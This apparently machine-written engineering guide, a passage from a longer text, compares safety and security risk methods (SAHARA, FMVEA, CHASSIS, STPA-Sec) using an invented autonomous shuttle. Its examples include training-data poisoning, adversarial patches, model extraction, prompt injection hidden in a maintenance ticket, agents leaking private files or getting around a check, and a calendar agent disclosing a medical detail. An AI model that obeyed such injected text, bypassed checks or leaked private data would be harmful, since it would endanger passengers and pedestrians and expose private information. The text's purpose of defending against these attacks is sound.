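| Prompt injection | None | None | None | Set aside, because the network takes no written instructions. Reopen if a language model can change vehicle settings |

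The energy-latency entry shows why security and safety engineers both need to see the table. A security engineer would file it under availability and might rate it a nuisance, but a safety engineer would calculate that at 5 metres per second, a detection that arrives half a second late adds 2.5 metres to the stopping distance.

Model extraction, or theft of the model, is worth keeping on the list of attacks because a stolen copy can help an attacker find inputs that the original mishandles. A team looking only for wrong outputs would cross it out, since the theft itself changes nothing on the road. CyberDefenders describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team queried a model that allocated cloud resources until they could build a working copy. They searched the copy for inputs that it mishandled, and used these to make the original approve requests it should have refused. Someone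 with a copy of the shuttle's network could test printed jackets thousands of times without going near a shuttle. Cao and colleagues relied on the same kind of knowledge of a model to design their altered traffic cones.

The record for model extraction should therefore link to every attack that extraction makes easier. Jaal and Bahsi point out that an attacker can steal a model file through a weakness in a network service, and that attacks on the learned component often require a conventional intrusion first. The lock on the shuttle company's maintenance port helps protect pedestrians, so the safety team should know if anyone removes it.

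### What the catalogues leave out

Catalogues contain attacks that somebody has already thought of. An analysis using ATLAS in September 2025 had about a third fewer entries to work from than one using the May 2026 release, although some of the new entries may just subdivide older ones.

A high rank in a catalogue is weak evidence of how often an attack happens. OWASP compared its experts' opinions with thousands of real incidents before settling the order of its 2026 list for language-model applications. Prompt injection came first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but one could use the same argument to defend almost any high rank that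 the incident data don't support. Analysts should use the list to decide which attacks to consider, and assess their likelihood separately.

The catalogues also concentrate on the model. BIML's nine components end at the model's outputs, so they don't include brakes or a second sensor. ATLAS is broader and includes tactics for moving through a network and stealing passwords. The agent list is broader still, and includes people approving a harmful action because an agent explained it confidently, as well as failures that spread through automated systems. None of them could include the shuttle's weakness, a camera miss in heavy spray, because that depends on how its maker combined the sensors.

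The entries rarely mention physical harm, so the team has to fill in the hazard column itself. MITRE describes the aim of its "impact" tactic as manipulating, interrupting, eroding confidence in or destroying "AI systems and data", then discusses business processes. Vassilev and colleagues mention in their introduction that altered images have made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, but their index lists such attacks only under "integrity violations".

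Testing does not necessarily close these gaps. In red teaming, specialists imitate attackers to find weaknesses in a system. A 2025 study by Anusha Sinha and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compared red teaming of generative AI with the older practice in cybersecurity. It found weaknesses in threat modelling (establishing who might attack which part of a system), tooling and impact assessment (establishing what a successful attack would do), according to OODA Loop's *Charting the Evolution of AI Red-Teaming Through a Cybersecurity Lens*. Weak threat modelling and impact assessment leave much the same gaps as the catalogues do.

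Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make a similar criticism in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, arguing that current work looks mainly for flaws in individual models and overlooks the wider system of people and technology around them. A red team hired to test the shuttle's network might report that a patterned jacket fools it in most frames, without checking whether the lidar detects the person wearing it. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, treat AI red teaming as a specialised form of cyber red teaming. If they are right, AI testers can borrow from a field with much more practice at attacking whole systems.

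### Working from the harm back to the attack

Analysts can also work in the opposite direction, starting with a hazard such as "no braking for a pedestrian" and then asking what would cause it and how someone could bring about each cause.

Starting from the attack catalogue and starting from the hazard would reveal different parts of the yellow bag attack. The catalogue entry for backdoor poisoning would lead an analyst to the bought images, but nothing in it would suggest spray. A safety engineer who started from the hazard would soon find the lidar's trouble in spray but, without having heard of backdoors, might consider only ordinary causes for the camera's misses.

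A team that starts from a catalogue also makes many comparisons that reveal no hazard, since ATLAS has some 170 entries to compare with every part of the system. Starting from harm focuses the team on the hazards that matter most, but depends on what the team can imagine.

At the concept stage, a team should start from the harm, because the design has few parts to match against a catalogue. Once the design has settled, any hazard that could injure someone is worth analysing in both directions, from the harm and from the catalogue. When a new version of the catalogue comes out, the team can run only the new entries through the four steps. If the way people use the shuttle changes, such as with a new route past a school, the team should start from the harm again, even if no new attack has appeared.

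A team that has done both can compare the results. If a catalogue entry leads to a hazard that is not on the list, the list was incomplete. A cause that matches no catalogue entry is harder to interpret, because the attack may be impossible, unpublished, or too simple to count as a technique, such as waiting for rain.

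## Combined worksheets: SAHARA, FMVEA, CHASSIS and paired HARA and TARA

A team that has collected hazards and attacks needs to record them together, so that each attack appears next to the harm it could cause. Several methods do this by extending a worksheet or diagram that engineers already use. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) surveys seven that researchers had tried on at least one control system. As an example of the harm an attack can cause, it cites a cyberattack in Lodz, Poland, that derailed four trams and injured 12 people.

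The methods differ in the order of work. With SAHARA, the team assesses safety first and then adds threats. With FMVEA and CHASSIS, the team enters failures and attacks in the same table or set of diagrams, in any order. Working in sequence suits a company that already has a safety assessment, but if the safety team overlooked a hazard, there will be no safety goal for it to compare the threats with.

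### SAHARA

SAHARA stands for security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment. Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015), in *SAHARA*, designed it for cars by joining HARA to STRIDE, Microsoft's six types of threat. Chockalingam and colleagues break it into five steps:

1. Carry out an ordinary HARA, which gives each hazard an ASIL, a safety goal and a safe state.
2. Use STRIDE to list the ways someone could attack the system.
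3. Score each threat for the resources it requires (R), the know-how it requires (K) and its criticality (T).
4. Combine the three scores into a security level (SecL).
5. Pass every threat with a criticality above 2 to the safety analysis, because it may violate a safety goal.

Resources and know-how describe what an attacker needs, and criticality describes how bad the result would be. Macher and colleagues use the classification to decide how many countermeasures to consider.

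The shuttle's safety goal is to brake for anyone in its path. The next table shows how a team might record three invented threats, using descriptions instead of scores.

| Threat | STRIDE type | Resources | Know-how | Pass to safety analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the camera model on the update server | Tampering | Ordinary computer | Network intrusion and machine learning | Yes |
| Flood the booking website with requests | Denial of service | Rented computers | Little | No |
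| Plant doctored images in the supplier's collection | Tampering | Ordinary computer | Machine learning | Yes, if the scorer knows that a camera miss can kill |

The fifth step sensibly depends on criticality alone, so a threat that could kill someone reaches the safety team even if it needs rare skills and a lot of money. But this works only if someone scores the criticality correctly. The shuttle's security team did not know that a camera miss could be fatal, so it might have given the doctored images a low score and never passed them on. The safety team should therefore help with the scoring, or at least check the threats that fell below the threshold.

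Cioroaica, Kar and Sorokos, in *Comparison of Safety and Security analysis techniques*, tried SAHARA and three other methods on a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together and copy the leader's speed. They found SAHARA's rating scheme sophisticated, but the method gave them no clear direction for finding threats. A team could use the attack catalogues for that.

*strideSEA* (2025) describes an extension of SAHARA that ranks threats with an adapted form of DREAD, which scores damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Counting affected users would help the shuttle team because one altered update reaches the whole fleet, while one printed jacket affects one encounter at a time.

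Engineers can also use SAHARA as the rating scheme inside a TARA. Dobaj, Ekert and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis, Risk Assessment and Design Patterns*, worked from a draft of ISO/SAE 21434 that prescribed no scheme for classifying risks. They named SAHARA and HEAVENS as options and chose HEAVENS for their study of a steering control unit, although Macher was a co-author. HEAVENS separately rates the effects on safety, money, the vehicle's operation, and privacy and legislation. SAHARA uses one criticality score for all of these, which is quicker but makes it harder to see afterwards why a threat scored highly.

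### FMVEA: adding attackers to a failure worksheet

Failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) extends failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a worksheet that lists how each part can fail. In *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues (2014) matched each element of a failure with an element of an attack. The vulnerability corresponds to the failure cause, the threat mode (how someone exploits the vulnerability) to the failure mode, and the threat effect to the failure effect. Unlike a worn part, which can fail by itself, a vulnerability has no effect until someone exploits it, so the team also has to name a threat agent, such as a criminal or an insider.

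The team divides the system into components and takes them one at a time. For each component it lists failure modes and threat modes separately, using the STRIDE types as prompts for the threats. It then works out the effects, severity and causes of both in the same table. For an attack, the last column is the attack probability, which is the sum of four scores from 1 to 3:

| Score | Reachability | Unusualness | Motivation | Capability |
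|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No network | Restricted | Opportunity target | Low |
| 2 | Private network | Commercially available | Mildly interested | Medium |
| 3 | Public network | Standard | Main target | High |

The system's susceptibility is the sum of reachability and unusualness, and the threat properties are the sum of motivation and capability. The name "unusualness" is misleading because the score rises as components become more common. Attackers know more about common components, so they find flaws in them more easily.

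Schmittner and colleagues demonstrated the method on a stand for testing engines. In the rows they published, an attacker pretends to be the stand's measuring device:

| What the attacker does | Severity | Score for an insider | Score for a hacker |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sends false measurements | Critical | 8 | 7 |
| Sends false reports of the device's condition | Marginal | 9 | 8 |
| Intercepts login details | Insignificant | 9 | 8 |
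| Intercepts configuration changes | Catastrophic | 8 | 7 |

The catastrophic attack, an insider's interception of configuration changes, could destroy the engine and the stand. It has a lower attack score than the theft of login details because it requires physical access, while the login details travel over a mobile phone connection. A team that sorted the table by attack score would therefore address the theft first. Chockalingam and colleagues recommend multiplying severity by probability to get a risk number. If severity ran from 1 for insignificant to 4 for catastrophic, the interception would score 32 and the theft 9.

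### One FMVEA row for the shuttle

The shuttle's model-update service makes a useful example because it connects the maker's computers to every vehicle. All the entries are invented.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Model-update service |
| Vulnerability | An intruder can reach the signing server from the internet |
| Threat agent | A skilled criminal who extorts money from transport operators |
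| Threat mode | Tampering: the criminal swaps the camera model before the server signs it |
| Threat effect | Shuttles install a network that misses anyone carrying a chosen object |
| System status | Normal driving in heavy spray |
| System effect | No braking for a pedestrian |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| System susceptibility | Reachability 3 + unusualness 2 = 5 |
| Threat properties | Motivation 2 + capability 3 = 5 |
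| Attack probability | 5 + 5 = 10 |

The service is on a public network and uses commercially available software. The criminal is highly capable but only mildly interested in this operator, since other operators would pay too. The total of 10 is towards the top of the scale, which runs from 4 to 12.

The attack score is not a probability. Schmittner and colleagues warn that their table "lacks a calibration with the failure probability" and rests on assumptions about how often attacks happen. Suppose the same worksheet has a row for an engineer releasing the wrong model by mistake, which past records show happens once in 2,000 updates. The team can't tell from the method whether an attack with a score of 10 is more or less likely than that mistake. The team can use the scores to compare attacks with one another, but it needs another basis for comparing attacks with failures.

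Schmittner and colleagues cite an experiment by the security company Trend Micro, which put imitation industrial systems online as decoys and recorded 39 attacks in the first 28 days. They think such figures might indicate the size of the threat but advise against using them in quantitative analysis.

Very different attackers can also have the same total. Of the 81 possible combinations of the four scores, ten add up to 10. An expert who comes across a standard system on a public network by chance scores 10, as does a moderately skilled attacker who has made a commercially available system on the same network a main target. Only the moderately skilled attacker is likely to keep trying after a failed attempt, so the team should record the four scores as well as their sum.

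The scoring also handles insiders poorly. In the engine example, Schmittner and colleagues gave the insider 3 for motivation and 1 for capability. With those scores, a hostile employee at the shuttle company would get 9 for the update service, one less than the outside criminal. The employee may already have permission to sign models, but this does not raise the score, because reachability describes the system's network connections and is the same for every attacker.

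The reachability score works even less well for poisoned training data. Someone who plants images with the supplier does not need to connect to the computer that trains the maker's models, because the maker will copy the images onto it. Yet if that computer had no network connection, reachability would be 1 and the criminal's total would fall from 10 to 8. A team using FMVEA on a learned component should therefore score how easily an attacker can get data into it by any route, including through purchased data.

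FMVEA can also overlook attacks with several stages because, as Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge, it considers only single causes. Dobaj and colleagues describe a real attack of this kind on a car. The attackers first studied the internal network messages of another car of the same model. They then broke into the target car's internet gateway and sent messages giving its speed as less than 5 km/h. The steering unit therefore accepted parking commands at high speed, which let the attackers steer the car remotely. In a worksheet, these steps could appear in three rows under three components, and the first might look harmless.

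The shuttle fails to brake only if there are two misses, which a single row cannot properly represent. As a workaround, the example row has "heavy spray" in the system status column. This reminds readers about the lidar, but the worksheet still cannot calculate how the two misses combine.

### CHASSIS: drawing how people misuse a system

CHASSIS, short for Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems, replaces the worksheet with diagrams and written scenarios. Its starting point is the use case, a description of how somebody uses the system to get something done. The work has three stages:

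1. The team writes and draws the use cases, with sequence diagrams that show who or what sends each message and in what order.
2. Safety, security and domain experts brainstorm ways each use case could go wrong. They record these as misuse cases, and draw attacks as misuse sequence diagrams and faults as failure sequence diagrams. From these they derive safety and security requirements.
3. The team discusses any requirements that conflict.

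The experts use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to help with the second stage. In this safety method, a group applies guide words such as "no", "late" and "other than" to each step of a process.

For the shuttle, one use case would be "release a new camera model". The supplier sends images, an engineer trains and tests the network, the server signs it, the update service distributes it and the shuttles install it. Applying the guide word "no" to the last step might lead the team to consider a shuttle that was out of range and kept its old model. That failure belongs in a failure sequence diagram. Applying "other than" to the first step leads to images other than the ones the maker ordered. The security expert could turn that into a misuse case in which an attacker supplies the images, and the safety expert would be there to explain what can happen when the camera misses something.

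CHASSIS could therefore have revealed the yellow bag attack, but only if the use case began with the purchase. A software engineer might start the diagram when the finished model reaches the signing server, and then nobody would apply a guide word to the images. The team should trace each use case back to the point where material first arrives from outside the company.

The method does not rank its findings. After a workshop, the shuttle team might have 40 misuse cases and would need a rating scheme from elsewhere to decide which to deal with first.

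### Effort and repeatability

Cioroaica and colleagues compared the methods on several practical points after applying them to the platoon:

| | SAHARA | FMVEA | CHASSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | List of functions | List of physical parts | Use cases and sequence diagrams |
| Rates risks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Requires domain expertise | No | No | Yes |
| Repeatability of results | High | High | Low |
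| Effort | Medium | Low | Medium |

These are largely the judgements of three researchers. They expected different teams to get similar results from FMVEA and SAHARA because both methods prescribe each step closely, but they did not test this by giving several teams the same system. The entries on domain expertise are also doubtful, because a team that knows little about shuttles can fill in a SAHARA or FMVEA table but is likely to get the severity wrong.

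Cioroaica and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Torkildson and colleagues that compared the effort of applying three methods to an autonomous boat. CHASSIS took about 50% more effort than FMVEA, and STPA-Sec took almost twice as much as FMVEA. On that evidence, if the shuttle maker's FMVEA took ten working days, CHASSIS would take about 15. Part of the difference comes from preparing diagrams, so a company that already has use cases and sequence diagrams would save some of it.

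FMVEA takes less effort but may give poorer coverage. Cioroaica and colleagues point out that it concentrates on individual components and their interactions, so a team can list many vulnerabilities and still miss a critical threat to the system as a whole.

### Running HARA and TARA side by side

Car makers already carry out a HARA for safety and a TARA for security, so they may prefer to coordinate the two instead of adopting another worksheet. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) proposed a way to do this for the neural networks that interpret camera images in automated vehicles. Both analyses start from the same description of the system. The teams then carry out the usual steps of each in parallel, identifying hazards and threat scenarios and assigning ASILs and security risk levels.

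The team links the two analyses by applying both to the same five limitations of neural networks, which come from earlier work on perception safety. Lack of generalisation means a network performs badly on scenes unlike its training data, and lack of efficiency means it needs a lot of computing power. Lack of explainability means engineers cannot tell why it gave an answer. A network that lacks plausibility may confidently report something impossible, such as a pedestrian floating in the air. One that lacks robustness can change its answer after a small change to the input, including a deliberate one.

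The next table gives some of the hazards and threats that Pavlitska and colleagues identified, with their security ratings.

| Limitation | Hazard | Threat scenario | Feasibility | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Vehicle hits an object it failed to detect in unfamiliar conditions | Attacker puts an unfamiliar object in front of the vehicle | Medium | High |
| Efficiency | Vehicle brakes or steers too late | Attacker uses rapid scene changes, such as flickering lights, to slow perception | Medium | Medium |
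| Explainability | Failures stay hidden because engineers cannot debug the model | Attacker causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium | Medium |
| Plausibility | False obstacles trigger wrong manoeuvres | Attacker inserts an object that makes no sense in the scene | Low | Medium |
| Robustness | Altered input causes a crash or a missed detection | Attacker puts a sticker on a vehicle so that the network sees empty road | Medium | High |
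| Robustness | As above | Attacker adds manipulated images to the training data | High | High |

Lack of generalisation and lack of robustness ranked as serious in both analyses. Lack of plausibility had a relatively low safety impact but a higher security risk, because an attacker can deliberately produce the strange objects that a vehicle would seldom meet by chance. An analyst who did only the HARA might have given it little attention.

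The two analyses can also rate related problems differently. In the HARA, Pavlitska and colleagues put late perception in the least controllable class because a driver could not take over in time. In the TARA, they rated an attack that delays the network's output as low risk and accepted it with monitoring, partly because they considered it hard to carry out. Both ratings could be right, but the workflow has no rule for reconciling them. The shuttle's teams would need to agree on the longest delay they can tolerate and then check whether the monitoring would detect it.

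This is a demonstration by the workflow's designers, who state that they assigned the risk levels by their own judgement, without incident data or an expert panel, and considered only cameras. The shuttle team should not copy the ratings. A "high" feasibility rating for poisoned images is reasonable for a maker that buys images without inspecting them, but much too pessimistic for one that photographs and labels its own. The lidar check would also change the assessment of several hazards.

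Choosing what to protect also needs more care. Pavlitska and colleagues listed six assets but set aside three, including the model update and training pipeline, because the networks' limitations do not directly affect those three. They still covered poisoning, as an attack on the network's behaviour. But the training pipeline and the update service are where the shuttle's maker could stop poisoning, so the team should keep both on the list.

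The workflow lets teams compare safety goals with security goals once they have both. *Safety goals in vehicle security analyses* proposes connecting them earlier. The security team takes each safety goal from the HARA, treats it as a security goal in the TARA, and assesses how feasible it would be for an attacker to violate it. At the shuttle company, "brake for anyone in the shuttle's path" would become a security goal. The security team would then have to ask what could make the camera and lidar miss someone, which would give it a reason to examine a purchase contract that contained no secrets. In SAHARA, information passes the other way, from security to safety, so a company could use both methods.

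### How far anyone has tried these methods on machine learning

The evidence is limited, and it is strongest for paired HARA and TARA, which Pavlitska and colleagues worked through for neural-network perception. They cite two earlier security studies. Ghosh and colleagues applied TARA to an automated vehicle's perception system in 2023, with altered traffic signs as one scenario. Grosse and Alahi assessed attacks on several driving tasks by exposure and severity in 2024, but did not carry out a complete TARA.

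No published work appears to apply FMVEA to a learned component. STRIDE-AI is closely related but is a separate method. Cioroaica and colleagues compared SAHARA, FMVEA and CHASSIS using a platoon example that tested messages between vehicles, with a roadside unit sending the leader a speed limit. Torkildson and colleagues studied an autonomous boat, but the effort figures don't measure how well the methods dealt with errors in learned perception.

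A team that wants to use FMVEA on a network can borrow entries from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), which lists deliberate and accidental failures together, as FMVEA does in its rows. The paper also reports that software developers and lawyers tended to interpret these failures as familiar software attacks, such as data theft. The STRIDE prompts could encourage the same habit. An analyst who reads "tampering" may think of someone altering a file on the shuttle and forget the images that the supplier sold to the maker months before.

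### Which method to use

The paired HARA and TARA should be the default for a car maker, because it has to produce both analyses anyway. Other companies have more freedom, and their choice depends mainly on what they already have and what they are worried about.

SAHARA suits a company with a finished HARA and very few security engineers, who can score a list of threats fairly quickly and send the safety team only those that might violate a safety goal. According to Schmittner and colleagues, FMVEA is best for a broad, qualitative analysis early in the design. It is also convenient where engineers already keep an FMEA, because they can add rows to it, and it takes the least effort of the methods compared on the boat. CHASSIS is worth the extra effort when the danger lies in what people or organisations pass to one another, such as training data from a supplier.

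The shuttle maker could reasonably use three of these methods: paired HARA and TARA for the whole vehicle, FMVEA for the update service, and a short CHASSIS workshop on buying images and releasing models. None of them would estimate how likely the camera and lidar are to miss the same person, which requires a model that can represent combinations of failures. If the company has time for only one change, it should give the security team the braking goal and ask how someone could violate it. That takes one meeting, and it would have given the team a reason to look at the image supplier.

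## Applying STPA-Sec to machine learning and AI agents

SAHARA and FMVEA start from threats or components and work up to the harm they could cause, whereas STPA-Sec starts from the harm. William Young and Nancy Leveson, who proposed STPA-Sec in 2013, distinguish tactics, which guard against particular threats, from strategy, which controls the system's own weaknesses. Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, compare the strategic approach to reinforcing a castle's walls regardless of who the enemy is.

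Young and Leveson's interest in losses that occur without any component failing suits AI agents, which choose which tools to use and in what order, and so can combine harmless tools in harmful ways. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case on GitHub in which injected instructions led an agent to read files in a private repository and then publish their contents. Reading files and publishing changes are both ordinary tasks for a coding agent.

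STPA-Sec follows the same steps as STPA, but analysts also consider attacks when they look for causes. In an invented example, the shuttle's operator uses a language model agent that reads maintenance tickets, looks up test records and can return a shuttle to service. The agent returns a shuttle that has failed its brake test.

### Losses and hazards

Doshi and colleagues identify losses by listing everyone the system affects and what each values, then restating each value as a loss to avoid. Passengers and pedestrians value their safety, and the hospital values a reliable service. People who report problems value their privacy, and on a hospital campus a ticket about a fall may mention the passenger's illness.

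| Loss | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Someone is injured | A shuttle with defective brakes is in service |
| The shuttle service stops | Sound shuttles are stuck in the depot |
| Private details leak | Ticket text reaches people with no right to see it |

The team inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "a shuttle with defective brakes must not be in service". They don't need to know about attackers yet, so safety and security staff can easily do this step together. According to Yu et al., STPA-Sec originally listed "vulnerabilities" here instead of hazards. Keeping the word "hazard" avoids confusion with weaknesses such as an unpatched server.

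### The control structure, and what a learned controller changes

The controller in a control loop uses feedback to form a process model, its representation of the state of the process it controls (Thomas, 2024, *STPA Introduction*). A control algorithm then chooses a command based on this model. In Thomas's example, a spacecraft's computer disables the thruster in flight because its process model contains the wrong location for the spacecraft.

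The shuttle team might draw these loops:

| Controller | Commands | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Instructions, overrides | Agent | Daily summary |
| Agent | Return to service, keep out of service | Fleet system | Tickets, brake-test records |
| Fleet system | Unlock, lock | Shuttle | Shuttle's status |
| Agent's developers | Train, release | The agent's model | Test results, error reports |

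In conventional software, an engineer can find the variable that records whether the brakes passed, but a learned controller has no such variable. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes this as a change from explicit logic and programmed rules to statistical models learned from data. The agent assesses a shuttle's state partly from the tickets it is given and partly from what it learned in training. It may have learned from other companies' repair logs that "closed" means "repaired", although this operator's mechanics also close duplicate tickets. A code review won't find that rule because nobody programmed it.

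A language model also receives feedback and instructions as the same kind of text. Doshi and colleagues note that agents often add a tool's output to the model's context, where it can influence all later reasoning. A ticket can mislead the agent, just as a false sensor reading can mislead an ordinary controller, but it can also contain instructions that the agent follows.

The last row of the table is there because training is itself a control loop. The developers are the controller, the model is the process they control, and test results are their feedback. For the shuttle's camera network, an unsafe control action in this loop would be releasing a model that misses some pedestrians. An attacker can interfere with the developers' control over the model by planting doctored training images, or with their feedback by altering the test images so that they misjudge the model. The training loop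 runs over weeks, while the braking loop runs in fractions of a second, so a mistake in training affects every braking decision on every shuttle until the next release.

Two works from MIT apply this kind of thinking to machine learning. Shukla, Parada and Pearlson (2021), in *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems*, trace the distinctive security problems of AI systems to components that traditional systems lack. Parada (2023), in *A Systems Theory Approach to Cybersecuring a Supervised Machine Learning System*, then used STPA-Sec on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the shuttle's pedestrian detector does. Parada chose a systems approach because models with millions or billions of parameters are hard to explain by examining their internals. The thesis gives generalised recommendations, so a team would still have to draw its own control loops, including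 its own supplier and update service.

### Unsafe control actions

STPA prompts analysts with four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the agent's "return to service" command, they give:

| Prompt | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not return a shuttle that has passed its tests | Sound shuttles stuck in the depot |
| Given | The agent returns a shuttle that failed its latest brake test | Defective shuttle in service |
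| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent returns a shuttle before the test that follows a repair | Defective shuttle in service |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The permission stays in force after a later test fails | Defective shuttle in service |

Many AI systems give answers instead of commands, which makes this step harder. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) analyses a proposed system that would answer military planners' questions about orders of more than 100 pages. It identifies 17 unsafe control actions, including "LLM provides non-factual response" and a failure to retrieve relevant records that exist. Some of these are closer to component failures than to commands. The harm comes when a planner acts on a wrong answer, so analysts should also record the decision the answer leads to.

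Schulker then compared the 17 entries with published measures of language models. Some of the measures were unrelated to the losses that mattered, and the research literature was no help in measuring cyber and information security risks. Similarly, a high score on a general question-answering test would be a poor measure of how often the maintenance agent returns a defective shuttle.

### Scenarios, with and without an attacker

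The team now asks how the agent could return a shuttle to service after it failed its latest brake test. In one scenario, there is no attacker. The shuttle passes a test on Monday. On Wednesday an attendant reports soft brakes, so a mechanic takes the shuttle out of service and tests it. It fails, but the test rig loses its network connection before it uploads the result. On Thursday the agent finds only Monday's pass and returns the shuttle to service.

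In another scenario, someone submits a ticket through the public fault-report form. The ticket contains hidden text telling the agent that a supervisor has waived the brake test. The agent takes this as a genuine instruction and returns the shuttle.

An attacker could also make the record stale by jamming the depot's wireless network. A failure worksheet would probably list the lost connection, and an attack catalogue would lead the team to the hidden text. STPA-Sec puts both causes under the same unsafe control action, so the team can look for one constraint that deals with them.

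Analysts should also consider commands that are correct but have no effect. Crombie (2025), who applied STPA to AI systems that process natural language, includes loss scenarios that do not arise from an unsafe control action. For example, the agent might correctly order a shuttle to stay out of service, but the order might never reach the fleet system.

### A constraint that blocks both causes

The operator could tell the agent to ignore instructions in tickets, but that would address only the hidden text and would depend on the model obeying. Telling the agent to check the dates of records would address only the stale record. Both measures leave the decision with the component that the attacker is trying to influence.

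A better constraint applies to the fleet system: it must not unlock a shuttle unless ordinary code has verified a signed record showing that the brakes passed their latest test. A signature alone is not enough, because Monday's pass has a valid one too. The code also has to know that the record is current, which the team could arrange as follows:

1. Whenever a shuttle leaves service or starts a brake test, the fleet system gives it a new random number and cancels the old one.
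2. The test rig puts the number, the shuttle's identity and the result into one record and signs it.
3. The agent can request the shuttle's return, but the fleet system's code checks the signature, identity, number and result, and refuses if any of them is wrong.

The code rejects Monday's pass because its number was cancelled, even though Wednesday's failure never arrived. The hidden text may still lead the agent to make the request, but the agent has no valid record to support it.

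The constraint fails if someone steals the rig's signing key, or if the agent can unlock shuttles by another route or edit the checking code. The agents that broke into Hugging Face put much of their effort into getting around a check, so the team should search for ways around this one and close them. The constraint also makes another hazard more likely, because a broken test rig would leave sound shuttles stuck in the depot.

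Asking a manager to approve each return would be weaker protection. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many confirmation requests get used to them. The manager would also see the same stale record as the agent.

Doshi and colleagues' example is a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. With no attacker involved, it moves a meeting and tells a colleague that the reason is an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. They derive two rules from their STPA. An email must not contain data that should be kept private from its recipient, and the agent must email everyone attending an event after every change to it.

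In Doshi and colleagues' design, a program outside the agent intercepts every tool call. It can block the call, require another call to follow, allow it without asking, or ask the user to confirm it. The program needs labels showing what each tool can do, how confidential the data are and whether the source is trustworthy. The researchers modelled the design in Alloy, a language for writing formal models that can be checked automatically. Without the program's rules, Alloy quickly found ways for private data to leak into an email. With them, it found no violation in any sequence of steps up to a fixed length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings.

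That check was done on a model, and they had yet to build the program for real agents. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If the shuttle operator labelled tickets from the public form as trustworthy, the rule could let the hidden instructions through even if it were perfectly enforced.

### A wargame with a drone swarm

Walsh and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, wanted to know how well STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. In March 2026 they presented a wargame about a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base. One human operator tells an AI agent what the swarm should do, and the agent sends mission commands through a server. A flight control system steers the drones, and a computer vision model reports what their sensors detect.

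The defenders (Blue) analysed the drone system with STPA-Sec and chose protections. The attackers (Red) had incomplete knowledge of the design and used a modified version of the method. Red chose which losses to cause, then worked out what any system of this kind would have to do: plan the mission, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, keep the drone stable on its route, and recognise and remember what to report. Blue's system had all five responsibilities, so Red could look for unsafe control actions without seeing the design.

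Both teams listed the same four losses: death or injury, loss of equipment, failure to defend the base, and loss of sensitive information. Blue put death or injury first, while Red put loss of sensitive information first. Their hazards also largely matched, which Walsh and colleagues attribute to hazards not depending on how engineers build the system. But Blue missed one hazard that Red found, "drone becomes uncontrollable". Several of Red's attacks, such as radio jamming, could plausibly cause it, and a team that leaves out a hazard has no reason to look for the commands that lead to it.

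Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks in detail. All are meant to cause the same unsafe control action, in which a drone issues no alert even though an unidentified person is present.

In one attack, Red disguised its forces as Blue's, because a system at Blue's own base must not raise the alarm about friendly troops. The attack failed because Blue had planned to identify its people with AprilTags, printed square markers that a camera can recognise. This result holds only if Blue controls the tags, since an intruder might photograph one and print a copy.

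In another, Red's forces wore adversarial patches, patterns designed to make the vision model overlook the wearer. Blue had considered training the model on such patterns and processing the images to weaken their effect. The players could not settle the outcome by discussion, and Walsh and colleagues concluded that doing so would require practical red teaming.

The third attack exploited a useful feature of the drones, which automatically leave their planned routes to investigate anything ambiguous. Red created ambiguous signals to draw a drone away from the real intruders. Blue had no protection against this, and the attack succeeded. It best illustrates Young and Leveson's argument, because it works without any component failing or anyone breaking into a computer.

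The overall counts were:

| Question | Attacks, out of 21 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Was the attack relevant to the system? | 20 | 95% |
| Did Blue fail to anticipate it? | 11 | 52% |
| Did it succeed at least partly? | 10 | 48% |

The accompanying list contains only 20 attacks. Just two, prompt injection in the physical environment and poisoning the agent's memory with false positives, are clearly aimed at a language model. Others drain batteries, stretch thin wires across a drone's path, confuse the lidar with mirrors or overwhelm the operator with alerts. This supports Walsh and colleagues' finding that the method gives red teams a broader view of the system than the one Sinha and colleagues criticised.

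Walsh and colleagues also conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks and protect against them, but the evidence for this is weaker. Blue anticipated only 10 attacks, fewer than half of the total. Walsh and colleagues do not report how many of those 10 failed, so readers cannot tell whether anticipating an attack helped Blue protect against it. No other team analysed the same drones with FMVEA or an attack catalogue, so it is also unclear whether anticipating 10 attacks is a good result or a poor one.

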